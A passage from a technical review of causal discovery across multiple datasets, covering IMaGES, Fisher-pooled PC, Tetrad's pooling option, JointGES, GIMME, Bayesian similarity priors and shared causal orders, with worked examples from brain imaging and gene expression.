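Averaging reduces noise but does not lower the effect size the search requires. With 100 rows per dataset and c = 1, the break-even correlation is about 0.21 for one dataset, and the root-mean-square correlation across ten datasets must still be about 0.21. The table gives the approximate chance that a single pair of variables passes the test when the true correlation is the same in every dataset.

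| Datasets of 100 rows | No true correlation | True correlation 0.15 | True correlation 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 26% | 83% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 22% | 96% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 11% | over 99% |

False edges from chance almost disappear, which matters in networks of realistic size. *A Computationally Efficient, Exploratory Approach to Brain Connectivity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of 40 brain regions with 60 true edges, which leaves 720 unconnected pairs. A method that finds 90% of the true edges and wrongly joins 5% of the unconnected pairs would return 54 true edges and 36 false ones.

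The results are worse in the middle column, where the true correlation is 0.15. With one dataset, the search finds the edge a quarter of the time by luck, and adding datasets makes this less likely. If all ten datasets came from the same distribution, one could stack them, and with 1,000 rows the search would find the edge about 98% of the time. IMaGES instead lets the coefficient differ between datasets and applies the full penalty for each one, so it misses weak effects even when they are present in every dataset. Only more rows per dataset or a smaller c would allow it to detect them.

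The score also ignores the sign of an effect, because the gain depends on r². If X raises Y in half of the datasets, with a correlation of 0.5, and lowers it equally strongly in the other half, each dataset of 100 rows gains 28.8, easily enough to add the edge. Stacking the datasets would have averaged the two effects to zero. Ignoring the sign is an advantage if effects reverse between people. But ten datasets with correlations of 0.15 get the same score whether all ten are positive or five are positive and five negative, even though ten matching signs would be quite unlikely by chance.

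### The penalty constant and false triangles

The constant c addresses a problem that averaging can't solve. A scanner records blood oxygen, not the activity of neurons, and the recording is noisy. When Y sits between X and Z in a chain, conditioning on the true Y makes X and Z independent, but conditioning on a noisy measurement of Y leaves some correlation between the measured X and Z. With enough data, the search adds an edge between X and Z, turning the chain into a triangle.

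Suppose the true correlations in the chain are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64, and 80% of the variance of each measured variable is signal. The measured correlations are then 0.64, 0.64 and 0.51, and the partial correlation of X and Z given Y is 0.17 instead of zero. With 500 time points per person, the false edge improves the fit by 15.3, more than the penalty of 6.2, so the search adds it. The same error occurs in every person's data, so scanning more people strengthens the evidence for the false edge.

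Raising c can remove the false edge, which in this example disappears once c reaches about 2.5. The two true edges each improve the fit by more than 260 and would remain until c reached about 42. *Six problems* turned this into a rule of thumb of raising c step by step until the output has no triangles, and keeping that graph. Manelis and Reder applied the rule through an option called "find first non-triangular", which starts with a low penalty and stops at the first graph without a triangle.

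The rule works when the leftover correlations are weaker than the true effects. But one value of c applies to the whole graph, so raising it to remove a triangle in one place can also remove a weak true edge somewhere else. At 500 time points, an effect with a measured correlation of 0.15 enters the graph when c = 1 and is lost when c = 2.5. The rule also treats every triangle as false. If X really affects Z both directly and through Y, the search raises c until one of the three true edges disappears. It is unknown how often brain regions are connected this way, but the arrangement is plausible.

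### Evidence from scans and simulations

*Six problems* applied the method to a rhyming task. The public record of a matching dataset, *Rhyme judgment* by Poldrack and Xue, lists 13 people, who judged whether pairs of words or invented words rhymed. Nine people had activity in all the regions of interest, so their scans could be included in the averaged score directly. The paper also adapted the method to people who lacked a region. A graph that runs from visual regions towards language regions is reassuring because it makes sense for this task, but no one knows the true graph, so the error rate can't be calculated.

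The paper estimated error rates with simulations that broke several assumptions of GES. The simulated brains had nonlinear effects and feedback loops. The blood response lagged behind the neural activity by a random amount in each region, some regions were missing at random for some people, and the noise was about as strong as in the rhyming data. Under these conditions, the procedure found the feed-forward part of the network that the group shared, though it was not meant to recover the feedback.

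A better-known test used simulations by Smith and colleagues (2011), who had tried 38 methods on 28 simulated conditions. Their model generated both the neural activity and the resulting blood signal. None of the methods reliably found and directed the connections without many errors. Ramsey, Hanson and Glymour (2011), in *Multi-subject search correctly identifies causal connections and most causal directions*, ran IMaGES on all the simulations and then used a second algorithm, LOFS, to direct the connections. In most conditions, nearly all the connections they found were real. Precision, the share of returned directions that were correct, was above 90% in most conditions, and recall, the share of true directions found, was above 80%. Manelis and Reder report that in the largest network, with 50 variables, IMaGES found over 95% of the connections and LOFS correctly directed over 80% of those.

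The 38 methods worked on one simulated person at a time, while IMaGES had several, so the comparison is not quite like for like. Ramsey and colleagues say that IMaGES's advantage did not come merely from the larger sample. But the simulated people in each condition had the same network by design, so the test shows that averaging works well when the common-graph assumption is true, not how often it is true of real people.

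Later users mostly had to judge the method by how plausible its output looked. *Discovering effective connectivity among brain regions from functional MRI data* ran GES on individual scans to see how stable the results were across people and repeated sessions with one person, and ran IMaGES on several datasets at once. Some of the connections IMaGES found agreed with what was already known about the regions. *Neural networks underlying contributions from semantics in reading aloud* used IMaGES to study reading and cited the disappointing results of the 38 methods as a reason to choose the analysis carefully.

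### The dispute over edge directions

IMaGES can direct an edge only when the equivalence class fixes its direction, so most of the arrows in these studies come from LOFS (Linear non-Gaussian Orientation, Fixed Structure). LOFS takes the connections as given and uses the distribution of the noise to direct them. If X causes Y and the noise terms are independent and not Gaussian, regressing Y on X leaves only Y's own noise. Regressing X on Y leaves a mixture of two noise terms, which tends to be closer to Gaussian than either term alone. LOFS therefore selects the directions that leave the least Gaussian residuals. Manelis and Reder measured how far the residuals were from Gaussian with the Anderson–Darling statistic, a standard test of normality.

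The step relies on fine detail in the data, and Manelis and Reder's results give reason to doubt it. The 16 people did a memory task at three levels of difficulty, saying whether a word matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. Manelis and Reder ran IMaGES and LOFS separately on seven conditions: the three tasks, the preparation for each, and rest. In the network that became more active with difficulty, eight of the connections they report, such as the one between the basal ganglia and the thalamus, appeared in all seven conditions. For each of the eight, LOFS chose one direction in two or three conditions and the opposite direction in the rest. On average, 2.4 of a connection's seven arrows disagreed with the majority, as one would expect if each direction were chosen by tossing a coin.

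LOFS more likely had too little data, at least for these edges, since the preparation periods supplied only 40 time points per person. Directions may really change between rest and a task, but it would be odd for them to change this often and in no clear pattern. The connections themselves were much more stable. They support the study's main conclusion, that some connections are always present while others appear during preparation and the task but not at rest. A shortage of data at rest doesn't explain the second group, since rest had at least 90 time points per person, more than preparation had.

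Lindquist and Sobel's objection was more general. They used the potential-outcomes framework, which defines a causal effect by comparing what would happen to the same unit under different treatments. For an arrow between two brain regions, this means asking how the second would have behaved if the first had been more or less active. Scans record only what did happen, so the answer depends on assumptions, such as the absence of hidden common causes. After others replied to their comment, Lindquist and Sobel repeated in *Cloak and DAG* (2013) that many researchers who use directed graphs are unaware of the assumptions they make.

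*Network discovery with DCM* (2011), which searches for networks using a different model of brain dynamics, raises the further objection that IMaGES considers only graphs without cycles. Regions of the cortex commonly send signals to each other in both directions, so an acyclic graph can represent only part of their interaction, and there may be no single correct direction for the arrow between two such regions.

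In reply, the method's supporters partly agreed. In *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms of Mind using fMRI*, Ramsey and Glymour write that searches such as GES and IMaGES find undirected connections with fair accuracy in the best available simulations, but that directions are "dicier". They still think directions can be found, because fMRI signals are far enough from Gaussian for methods like LOFS to work.

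That defence depends on how well the simulations represent real scans. *Increasing robustness of pairwise methods for effective connectivity in magnetic resonance imaging* (2019) describes a direction-finding method that had done well on Smith's simulations but did no better than chance on recordings from rats in which the true direction was known. The paper names two possible confounds in real data. Noise levels can differ between the sending and receiving regions, and the noise can be non-Gaussian. Either could mislead a method that infers direction from the shape of a distribution. The method wasn't LOFS, so the result doesn't directly refute LOFS, but it does weaken the benchmark that supports it.

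Some researchers have responded by claiming less about individual edges. In *Causal Discovery for fMRI data*, Rawls, Andrews and colleagues (2023) list nine difficulties, including cycles, hidden variables, smoothing that blurs neighbouring regions together, and scans that are too slow to follow neural activity. They searched for a separate graph for each person, using 360 regions and 2,400 scan volumes, and inferred the directions of edges with a method that allows cycles of three or more regions. Because they had no remedy for hidden common causes, they reported overall properties, such as how efficiently the network connects distant regions, rather than individual edges.

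### Combining tests instead of scores

A test-based search such as PC can also pool datasets without stacking them. Tillman (2009), in *Structure learning with independent non-identically distributed data*, proposed changing only how PC tests independence. Whenever PC tests whether X and Y are independent given some set Z, the modified version runs the test in each dataset, combines the p-values into one, and compares that with the usual threshold. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if X and Y are independent given Z.

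To combine them, Tillman recommends Fisher's method, which computes

T = −2 Σ ln pᵢ.

If X and Y are independent in every one of m datasets, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and T follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For two datasets, the combined p-value is P(1 − ln P), where P is the product of the two. In Tillman's example, two studies both give p = 0.06. Neither result passes the 0.05 threshold, nor does their average, but two such results together are less likely than one. Fisher's method gives a combined value of 0.024, so the search keeps the edge.

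Combining p-values with Fisher's method lets weak effects accumulate, unlike averaging scores. In ten datasets of 100 rows with a correlation of 0.15 in each, every test gives p = 0.14. The combined p-value is about 0.005, so a pooled PC keeps an edge that IMaGES leaves out. Small biases also accumulate. With 100 time points per person, the false edge from the noisy chain above gains only 3.1 on average and stays out of the IMaGES graph at c = 1. Its p-value is about 0.09 in each person, but 0.0003 when combined across ten people. The safer approach depends on whether weak effects or shared measurement errors are the bigger worry.

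Tillman first tested the method on random graphs with 15 and 40 variables, generating two datasets with different parameters for each graph. In some cases, two datasets of 50 rows gave better results than one dataset of 100. Tillman then tested it on three standard test networks, generating one dataset of 2,500 rows from each network's usual probabilities and another from random probabilities. The table shows the average number of missed and false edges.

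| Network (true edges) | One dataset: missed | False | Stacked: missed | False | Fisher: missed | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm (46) | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 123.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Insurance (52) | 16.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 109.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Hailfinder (66) | 34.0 | 33.0 | 4.0 | 113.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Stacking found most of the true edges but added more than 100 false ones, even though Tillman standardised the datasets first. It was also slow, because PC has to run more tests for every extra edge. The Alarm network took 24 minutes on stacked data and 7 seconds with Fisher's method. Stacking failed much more clearly here than in the brain-imaging dispute, where merging mainly caused missed edges. Tillman's samples were larger and the two sets of probabilities had little in common, both of which make Yule's effect worse.

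The single-dataset results do not vary across the 100 repetitions, which suggests that they come from one fixed sample. The size of the improvement from using several datasets is therefore less certain than it appears in the table. Directions improved less consistently than connections. Fisher's method cut direction errors from 76 to 25 on Hailfinder but only from 39.0 to 38.5 on Insurance.

Other ways of combining p-values did worse than Fisher's method. One uses only the largest p-value, so a single dataset with a weak result can remove a true edge. On Alarm it missed 6.2 edges, compared with 0.7 for Fisher's method. Stouffer's method, which converts each p-value to a normal score and adds the scores, produced 61 false edges on Hailfinder. This is probably because Tillman used a two-sided version, which also treats unusually high p-values as evidence against independence. For example, it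 combines two p-values of 0.99 into 0.001, so the search would keep an edge that neither dataset supports.

Fisher's method, like IMaGES, ignores the sign of an effect. Liu and colleagues developed a group version of PC that uses the sign. For each person, they convert the partial correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). With n rows and p conditioning variables, the sampling error of z is roughly normal with variance 1/(n − p − 3). They model each person's true z as a group average plus an individual deviation, and test whether the group average is zero. If ten people each had a correlation of 0.15 and 100 rows, and hardly differed from one another, the average would be almost five standard errors from zero and the test would keep the edge. If half the group had a correlation of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the average would be zero and the test would remove the edge. IMaGES would omit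 the edge in the first case and keep it in the second. The signed test suits questions about the typical person, while the unsigned score is better suited to finding whether any influence exists.

### The software in 2026

The main implementation is in Tetrad, a free causal discovery program from Carnegie Mellon University. Its manual used to list two algorithms. IMaGES ran the averaged score with FGES, and IMaGES-BOSS ran it with BOSS, a newer search that looks for a good ordering of the variables. According to the current manual page, Tetrad's *IMaGES*, neither is a separate algorithm any more. IMaGES is now an option called poolDataSets, which works with any Tetrad search that uses a score or an independence test.

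When the option is on, a score-based search combines the datasets' scores into one, and a test-based search combines p-values by Fisher's method, as Tillman proposed. When it is off, which is the default, Tetrad searches each dataset separately and returns one graph for each. The change lets users pool datasets with better searches than GES and with scores for other kinds of data. BIC-type scores still have the penalty constant, which is called penaltyDiscount. Background knowledge, such as a list of forbidden edges, applies to all the datasets at once.

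Tetrad offers two ways to weight datasets, and the choice matters when their sizes differ. By default, it takes a plain average of the scores, which gives every row the same weight because larger datasets produce larger gains. Suppose X and Y have a correlation of 0.2 in one dataset of 2,000 rows and zero in nine datasets of 100 rows. Adding an edge between X and Y improves the large dataset's score by 74 after the penalty and worsens each small dataset's score by 4.6. The average gain is 3.3, so the method adds the edge. The alternative rescales the scores so that a dataset's influence doesn't depend on its size. If this meant dividing each score by the dataset's number of rows, the nine small datasets would outweigh the large one and the method would leave the edge out. The default makes sense if the datasets really share a graph, because the largest one is then the best evidence about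 it. The alternative is safer if the largest dataset may be unusual.

Frazier-Logue and Hanson's R package, *IMaGES*, is a separate implementation built on the pcalg package. Version 0.1.1 follows the 2010 method more closely and also considers turning edges. Along with the common graph, it returns the coefficients for each dataset and their means and standard errors, which makes it easy to see whether an edge has the same sign in every dataset.

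Tetrad's manual recommends pooling for scans of several people doing the same task, studies across several sites or scanners, and repeated sessions. It assumes that the datasets share one causal structure, and advises comparing separate graphs to study differences between mechanisms. It also assumes that the datasets are independent, which repeated sessions with the same person may not be. Dependence distorts pooled tests more than it distorts averaged scores. As an extreme case, entering the same dataset four times changes a p-value of 0.10 to 0.018 under Fisher's method but leaves the averaged score unchanged.

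Pooling does not protect against hidden common causes, because a cause that affects everyone produces the same false edge in every dataset. When these are present, Tetrad recommends a pooled version of a search that allows for hidden variables, such as GFCI, which combines a greedy search with the tests of FCI. Tetrad measures how stable an edge is by resampling rows within each dataset. This shows how much the result depends on the particular moments of recording, but checking whether a different group of people would give the same graph would require resampling the people as well.

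## Searching for graphs that are similar but not identical

IMaGES assumes that every dataset comes from the same graph, but datasets often have less in common. Two subtypes of a cancer may share most of their gene regulation and differ in a few links, and people resting in a scanner may be thinking about different things. Several methods allow each dataset its own graph and use the other datasets to help find it. They differ mainly in what they assume the datasets share.

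### What datasets can share

The table gives a small example of each possibility. A causal order is a list of the variables in which every arrow points from an earlier variable to a later one.

| What the datasets share | Dataset A | Dataset B | Suitable search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | X → Y, coefficient 0.5 | X → Y, coefficient 0.5 | Stack the rows |
| The graph only | X → Y, coefficient 0.8 | X → Y, coefficient 0.2 | Pooled score |
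| Most edges | X → Y → Z | X → Y → Z and X → Z | Separate graphs that the method pulls together |
| The causal order only | X → Y | X → Z ← Y | Separate graphs with one order |
| Nothing | X → Y → Z | Z → X | Separate searches |

The graphs in the fourth row share no edges, but both fit the order X, Y, Z. No order fits both graphs in the last row, because X must come before Z in A and after Z in B.

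A shared order is plausible when something outside the data fixes the direction of influence. In a feedforward neural network, for example, features in earlier layers can affect those in later layers but not the reverse, however the network is trained. Two graphs can share most of their edges without sharing an order, as when they agree on nine edges but the tenth points in opposite directions.

### What a pooled score returns when the graphs differ

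Because IMaGES averages the gains, a large gain in a few datasets can add an edge to the common graph even if the rest gain nothing. Suppose X and Y have a correlation of 0.5 in some datasets and zero in the others, with 1,000 rows in each. Adding the edge gains 288 in each dataset that has it, and the penalty is 6.9, so the edge enters the common graph if about one dataset in 40 has it. The table shows how this share depends on the number of rows, ignoring the small gains that chance adds.

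| Rows per dataset | Penalty | Share of datasets needed, correlation 0.5 | Share needed, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 16% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

With small datasets and moderate effects, the result can resemble a majority vote, but as the datasets grow, it moves towards the union graph. Raising the penalty constant c doesn't restore the majority vote. At 1,000 rows, c would have to be about 21 before an edge with a correlation of 0.5 had to be present in half the datasets to be included. The search would then leave out any edge with a correlation below 0.37, even one present in every dataset.

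The search may also fail to return the union. Suppose again that some datasets come from X → Y and the rest from Y → Z, so the union is X → Y → Z. X and Z are independent in every dataset, with or without conditioning on Y, so the collider X → Y ← Z fits equally well with the same number of edges. The search then returns one of the two graphs by chance.

Datasets that disagree about an edge's direction cause a different error. Suppose there are only two variables, and X causes Y in half the datasets while Y causes X in the rest. All the datasets have the same equivalence class, so the search returns X — Y, which doesn't reveal the disagreement. Now add a variable Z that causes Y in every dataset, so that half the datasets come from X → Y ← Z and half from Z → Y → X. With 1,000 rows and coefficients of 0.5 between standardised variables, the search first joins X and Y and then adds Z as a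 second parent of Y. X and Z are correlated in the second half of the datasets, so joining them gains 32 on average across all the datasets, against a penalty of 6.9. The final graph joins all three pairs without arrows, so it loses the collider and includes an edge between X and Z that is in no dataset's own graph. Following the rule of thumb from brain imaging and raising c to about 4.7 would remove the extra edge, but the result would be X → Y ← Z, which is wrong for half the datasets.

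Costa, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *A group analysis using the Multiregression Dynamic Models*, show these problems on a more realistic scale. They simulated brain scans for 30 people, ten from each of three graphs over 12 regions, with 1,158 time points per person, and tested how well each method found the 24 edges that most of these people had. Searching for one graph using the summed scores of all 30 people found 71% of those edges and wrongly included 13% of the other possible edges, though some of the extra edges may have been real in a minority of people. Searching for each person's graph separately and keeping the edges that appeared in most of the graphs found 88% and wrongly included 5%.

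Costa and colleagues also grouped the people by the similarity of their graphs, which recovered the three groups exactly. Pooling worked well within these groups, where people had the same graph. Summing the scores in each group found 83% to 96% of its edges, with 4% to 6% false inclusions.

### JointGES: a union first, then a graph for each dataset

*High-Dimensional Joint Estimation of Multiple Directed Gaussian Graphical Models* (Wang, Segarra and Uhler, 2018) presents JointGES, a method whose first stage estimates the union of the graphs. This stage runs GES on a score that combines the fit in every dataset, weighted by the number of rows, and penalizes each edge. The score has the same form as IMscore. The penalty for an edge is the same whether the edge improves the fit in one dataset or in all of them, which favors graphs that overlap.

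The second stage finds each dataset's own graph within the union. For each dataset, it regresses each variable on its parents in the union using the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and keeps the parents with nonzero coefficients. If the union contains X → Y → Z and X → Z, but X has no direct effect on Z in one dataset, the lasso should remove X → Z from that dataset's graph. This stage cannot add an edge that the first stage missed or reverse one that it directed wrongly.

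JointGES assumes that all the graphs fit one causal order. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable for gene regulation, where links may appear or disappear between tissues but generally don't change direction. With a fixed number of variables, unlimited data and faithfulness, the first stage finds the equivalence class of the union. One can then run the second stage on every DAG in that class and keep the sparsest result. Faithfulness here means that any independence present in all the datasets must follow from the union graph. The tie between the chain and the collider shows that this can fail even when each dataset is faithful to its own graph.

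The main theorem covers problems with many variables and explains why joint estimation can help. For K datasets that overlap heavily, the bound on the error is K times smaller than for separate estimation, because it depends on the total number of rows. The theorem has three important limits:

- It applies to the graphs with the best possible score, which a greedy search may not find. Wang and colleagues say that JointGES itself is not consistent in general in this setting.
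- The best-scoring graphs may still have the wrong causal order.
- The union must not have many more edges than the average graph, even when one rewrites all the graphs to fit a wrong order. Under a weaker version of this condition, the guarantee covers at least one of the datasets but not necessarily the others.

In simulations, Wang and colleagues divided 600 rows equally among three or five datasets with 100 variables. The graphs shared about 100 edges, and each had 30 more of its own. JointGES was generally more accurate than separate GES searches, but less accurate at the smallest of five penalties. Wang and colleagues attribute this to insufficient overlap between the graphs. The penalty may also have contributed, because it didn't increase with the number of datasets, while chance correlations from every dataset add up. According to the score's formula, with five datasets and the smallest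 penalty, adding an edge between two unrelated variables would improve the score almost half the time.

They also applied the method to 76 genes involved in cell death, measured in patients with ovarian cancer. One dataset contained 83 patients with a subtype that has poor survival, and the other contained 168 patients with the remaining subtypes. They repeated the searches on subsamples to remove unstable edges, and the table shows how many edges remained for each method.

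| Method | Poor-survival subtype | Other subtypes | Edges in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| JointGES | 50 | 73 | 48 |
| Separate GES | 68 | 101 | 32 |
| Separate PC | 14 | 30 | 9 |

JointGES made the two graphs much more alike, but its penalty favours overlap, so this is weak evidence that the real networks are alike. Wang and colleagues suggest that the poor-survival subtype may lack some important links, since every method found fewer edges in it. But that subtype also had half as many patients, which alone would lead a search to find fewer edges.

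### GIMME: edges that most people have

GIMME (Group Iterative Multiple Model Estimation) uses a vote, whereas IMaGES uses an average. The Gates research group maintains the software and credits the general algorithm to a 2012 paper by Gates and Molenaar. GIMME fits a linear model to each person's time series, with effects that act at the same time point or one time point later.

*Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill*, a study of children in their first months of school, describes GIMME's group search. The search starts with no connections between regions. For each possible edge, it tests in each person's data whether adding the edge would significantly improve the fit, using a stricter threshold when there are more people. If an edge passes in at least 75% of people, GIMME adds it to everyone's model, with a separate coefficient for each person. It repeats this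 until no other edge qualifies.

GIMME then adds edges to each person's model, starting from the group edges. According to *Organizing Heterogeneous Samples Using Community Detection of GIMME-Derived Resting State Functional Networks*, this makes individual connections much more reliable. GIMME stops adding edges when two of four standard measures of fit reach conventional thresholds, according to *Data-driven connectivity profiles relate to smoking cessation outcomes*. It also removes edges that stop being significant as it adds others. Some versions search for subgroup edges after the group stage and before the individual stage. *Sex, Neural Networks, and Behavioral Symptoms Among Adolescents With Multisite Pain* required these edges to improve the fit for at least 51% of a subgroup.

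With enough time points, every real edge passes its test, and GIMME's group graph contains the edges that at least three quarters of people have. More data also moves IMaGES towards the union. With few time points, GIMME can miss edges that everyone has. Suppose 25 people each have 100 independent time points and a true correlation of 0.3 between two regions. If the threshold is 0.05 divided by 25, the edge passes in only about half of the people, and GIMME needs 19. IMaGES would add the edge, because the average gain is more than 9 and the penalty is 4.6. GIMME could still recover it at the individual stage, but only for people whose own data support it.

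The choice of method can change the result considerably. *Characterizing heterogeneity in early adolescent reward networks* compared GIMME with a single model of the aggregated data. GIMME found 19 group edges. The aggregate model lacked five of these and had ten edges that were not in GIMME's group graph. The true network is unknown, so the comparison cannot show which method was more accurate.

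### Priors that pull the graphs together

GIMME treats an edge as either a group edge or an individual one. Bayesian methods can share information more gradually by giving each dataset its own graph and making graphs that differ from the group's less probable in advance. Costa and colleagues use the prior

P(Gᵢ | G) ∝ exp(−λ dᵢ),

where Gᵢ is the graph of person i, G is the group graph and dᵢ is the number of arrows that only one of the two contains. The odds that a person agrees with the group about a given arrow are e^λ to 1. That is about 2 to 1 for λ = 0.7 and 20 to 1 for λ = 3. If λ = 0, the prior has no effect and each person's graph depends only on that person's data. A very large λ forces everyone to have the same graph.

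The group graph lowers the BIC penalty by 2λ for each edge it contains and raises it by 2λ for any other edge. With 100 rows and λ = 1, the penalty falls from 4.6 to 2.6 for an edge in the group graph and rises to 6.6 for one outside it. The correlation needed to include an edge changes from 0.21 to 0.16 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The person's own data can still outweigh the group graph at this λ, but with the same 100 rows and λ above 2.3, every group edge enters the person's graph whatever the data show. The full method averages over possible group graphs according to how well they fit everyone's data, rather than treating one as known.

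Costa and colleagues tested five values of λ on scans of 15 people in five conditions, including rest, finger tapping and watching a film. The score was highest at λ = 0.7, which suggests only weak sharing, but other criteria favoured other values. The next value they tested was 10, which corresponds to odds of 22,000 to 1, so the best value could lie anywhere in a wide range around 0.7.

Related methods make different assumptions about order and grouping. *Exact Estimation of Multiple Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Oates, Smith and colleagues, 2014) uses integer programming to find the best-scoring set of graphs exactly, without requiring a common order. *Bayesian joint inference for multiple directed acyclic graphs* (Lee and Cao, 2020) uses a prior that encourages similar graphs across all groups. *Joint estimation of multiple related biological networks* (2013) connects individual networks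 through an unobserved shared one, and gives a sufficient condition for joint estimation to be more efficient than separate estimation. When the groups are unknown, *A Unified Framework for Structure-Aware Clustering and Heterogeneous Causal Graph Learning* (2026) assigns people to clusters and learns the graphs at the same time, so similarity between the graphs determines the clusters.

### One causal order for many graphs

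A shared order is useful even when the graphs have few edges in common. *Leveraging heterogeneity for identifiability* (Chang and Taskin, 2026) searches for the order that allows the simplest well-fitting graphs across all the datasets. With a wrong order, the graphs for some datasets need extra edges.

Suppose dataset A comes from X → Y → Z and dataset B from X → Z ← Y. Data from A alone cannot distinguish the chain from its reverse. But if Z were not last in the order, B would need three edges instead of two. The order with the best combined score therefore has Z last, which also means that the arrow between Y and Z in A points to Z. The order of X and Y remains unknown. Chang and Taskin prove that no score that treats equivalent graphs alike can do better, since the first two variables in an order are always interchangeable. If A and B had the same graph, B would give no new information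 about direction.

The algorithm starts from a random order and repeatedly proposes moving one variable to a different position. For each proposed order, it selects each variable's parents from the variables earlier in the order, separately in each dataset, and adds up the scores. It always accepts an order with a higher posterior probability and sometimes accepts one with a lower probability, to escape local optima. The share of sampled graphs that contain an edge estimates the probability of that edge. The datasets influence one another only through the order, so finding an edge in one dataset doesn't make the same edge more likely in another.

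Chang and Taskin generated random graphs with 40 variables and about 30 edges each, which shared only the order of their variables. The estimated graph had 8.8 errors on average with one dataset of 4,000 rows, while each graph had 1.9 on average when the 4,000 rows were divided among 20 datasets. A reversed arrow counts as two errors.

They also compared their method with others on five datasets of 240 rows and 100 variables. The table shows the average number of errors per graph. The method muSuSiE-DAG is an earlier Bayesian search over orders.

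| Edges shared by all + edges specific to each | PC | Separate GES | JointGES | muSuSiE-DAG | Chang and Taskin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + 50 | 36.9 | 7.3 | 47.2 | 34.9 | 9.1 |
| 100 + 20 | 39.6 | 12.0 | 25.5 | 38.9 | 9.8 |
| 100 + 50 | 51.4 | 26.2 | 35.4 | 71.6 | 7.5 |

The new method was the most accurate in two settings, by a wide margin in the densest one, and separate GES was the most accurate in the third. Separate GES also beat JointGES in all three, contrary to what Wang and colleagues generally found. One reason may be that each dataset had more rows here, so there was less to gain from using the other datasets. Chang and Taskin also tuned the penalty of their own method but took the parameters for the other methods from an earlier paper, and JointGES is sensitive to its penalty.

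The JointGES figures in the first two rows are doubtful. The rates of missed and false edges that Chang and Taskin report imply about 29 errors in the first setting and 49 in the second. Even with those counts, separate GES would make fewer errors than JointGES.

The method tolerates some disagreement about the order. In a test with 20 datasets that each had their own order, joint estimation was more accurate than separate estimation when two datasets typically put 15% of variable pairs in opposite orders, but less accurate when they disagreed about 25% or more. Of the recent methods compared directly with separate GES, this one has the strongest results, but its accuracy is known only for simulated linear Gaussian data. Chang and Taskin also applied it to the activity of 41 genes in brain cells, using 17 datasets from people with depression and 16 from controls. The estimated networks had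 more edges for the controls, but the true networks are unknown.

### Checking for a common graph

One check is to measure how much the fit worsens when all the datasets have to use the same graph. Search each dataset separately to find its best graph Gᵢ, then search with the pooled score to find the best common graph G. If Sᵢ is a log score for dataset i, with higher values better, the cost of sharing is

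D = Σ Sᵢ(Gᵢ) − Σ Sᵢ(G).

If the searches find the best graphs, D is never negative, because G is also a candidate in each dataset's separate search. D is usually positive even when the common-graph assumption is true, because separate searches also fit noise.

Costa and colleagues computed D for every pair of people in their simulation. It averaged about 13 for people with the same graph and 603 for people with different graphs. D is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, so 13 would normally be overwhelming evidence against a common graph, yet here it was the average for people who shared one. D therefore needs a baseline. For a simple one, one can simulate new datasets from the fitted common graph, using each dataset's own coefficients and number of rows, and repeat both searches. If the real D is far above the simulated values, the datasets probably differ in more than their coefficients.

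Costa and colleagues used D to group 32 real people scanned at rest and found six subgroups, one of which contained a single person. Some connections, including the one between the left and right amygdala, were strongest in one direction in one subgroup and in the opposite direction in another. If these differences are real, the assumption of a common order also fails. However, directions are the least reliable part of such graphs, so the subgroups are better supported than the reversals.

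Looking at the gain from each edge in each dataset also helps. With 40 datasets of 1,000 rows each, a mean gain of 7.2 could come from a correlation of 0.5 in a single dataset or from correlations of about 0.085 in all 40. The edge would be added to the common graph in either case, but only the second case is evidence that the datasets share it.

Predicting a left-out dataset tests whether the common graph applies to new cases. An analyst finds a common graph from all the other datasets, estimates its coefficients on half of the left-out dataset's rows, and measures how well it predicts the other half. The analyst then does the same with a graph found from the first half alone. If the dataset's own graph predicts better, the common graph is missing something real. But with few rows, the common graph can predict better even if it is wrong in places, because the dataset's own graph contains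 more errors from noise.

Costa and colleagues used a related test on the 15 people in five conditions. They compared each person's network in each condition with networks predicted from the other 14 people in each of the five conditions. With the strongest sharing, the closest prediction came from the correct condition 27% to 47% of the time, depending on the condition, compared with 20% by guessing. Networks from the same condition therefore had something in common, but usually not enough to identify the condition.

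The third check compares the disagreement between datasets with the disagreement inside one dataset. It splits each dataset into random halves, searches every half separately, and counts the edges that differ between the resulting CPDAGs. It uses CPDAGs because comparing individual DAGs would count arbitrary choices of direction as differences. If two halves of one person's data give graphs that differ by 18 edges, and halves from different people give graphs that differ by 20, then noise alone produces nearly as much disagreement as there is between people. If halves from the same person differed by only 6 edges, most of the disagreement between people would be real. Separate GES searches of the ovarian cancer data agreed on only 32 edges, but without this baseline we cannot tell how much of the disagreement is biological.

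The halves should all have the same number of rows, because larger samples give more stable graphs. In time series, random halves of a recording contain neighbouring moments from the same slow fluctuations, which makes them look more alike than independent recordings would. Splitting the recording into earlier and later halves reduces this problem, but a real change during the session would then count as noise.

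## Using the differences between datasets to find the direction of causes

Differences between datasets, which the searches described so far treat as an obstacle, can also help show the direction of causes. A change in one mechanism affects the data differently depending on which way the arrows point, so a search that uses these differences can direct edges that conditional independences leave undirected.

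Suppose Y = 0.8X + noise in two datasets, and the noise has variance 0.36 in both. The variance of X is 1 in the first dataset and 4 in the second. The table shows the results of regressing each variable on the other.

| Regression | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Y on X: slope | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Y on X: residual variance | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| X on Y: slope | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| X on Y: residual variance | 0.36 | 0.49 |

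In the true direction, X → Y, only the distribution of X differs between the two datasets, and the regression of Y on X stays the same. If Y caused X instead, explaining the data would take two changes, a rise in the variance of Y from 1 to 2.92 and a change in the mechanism of X.

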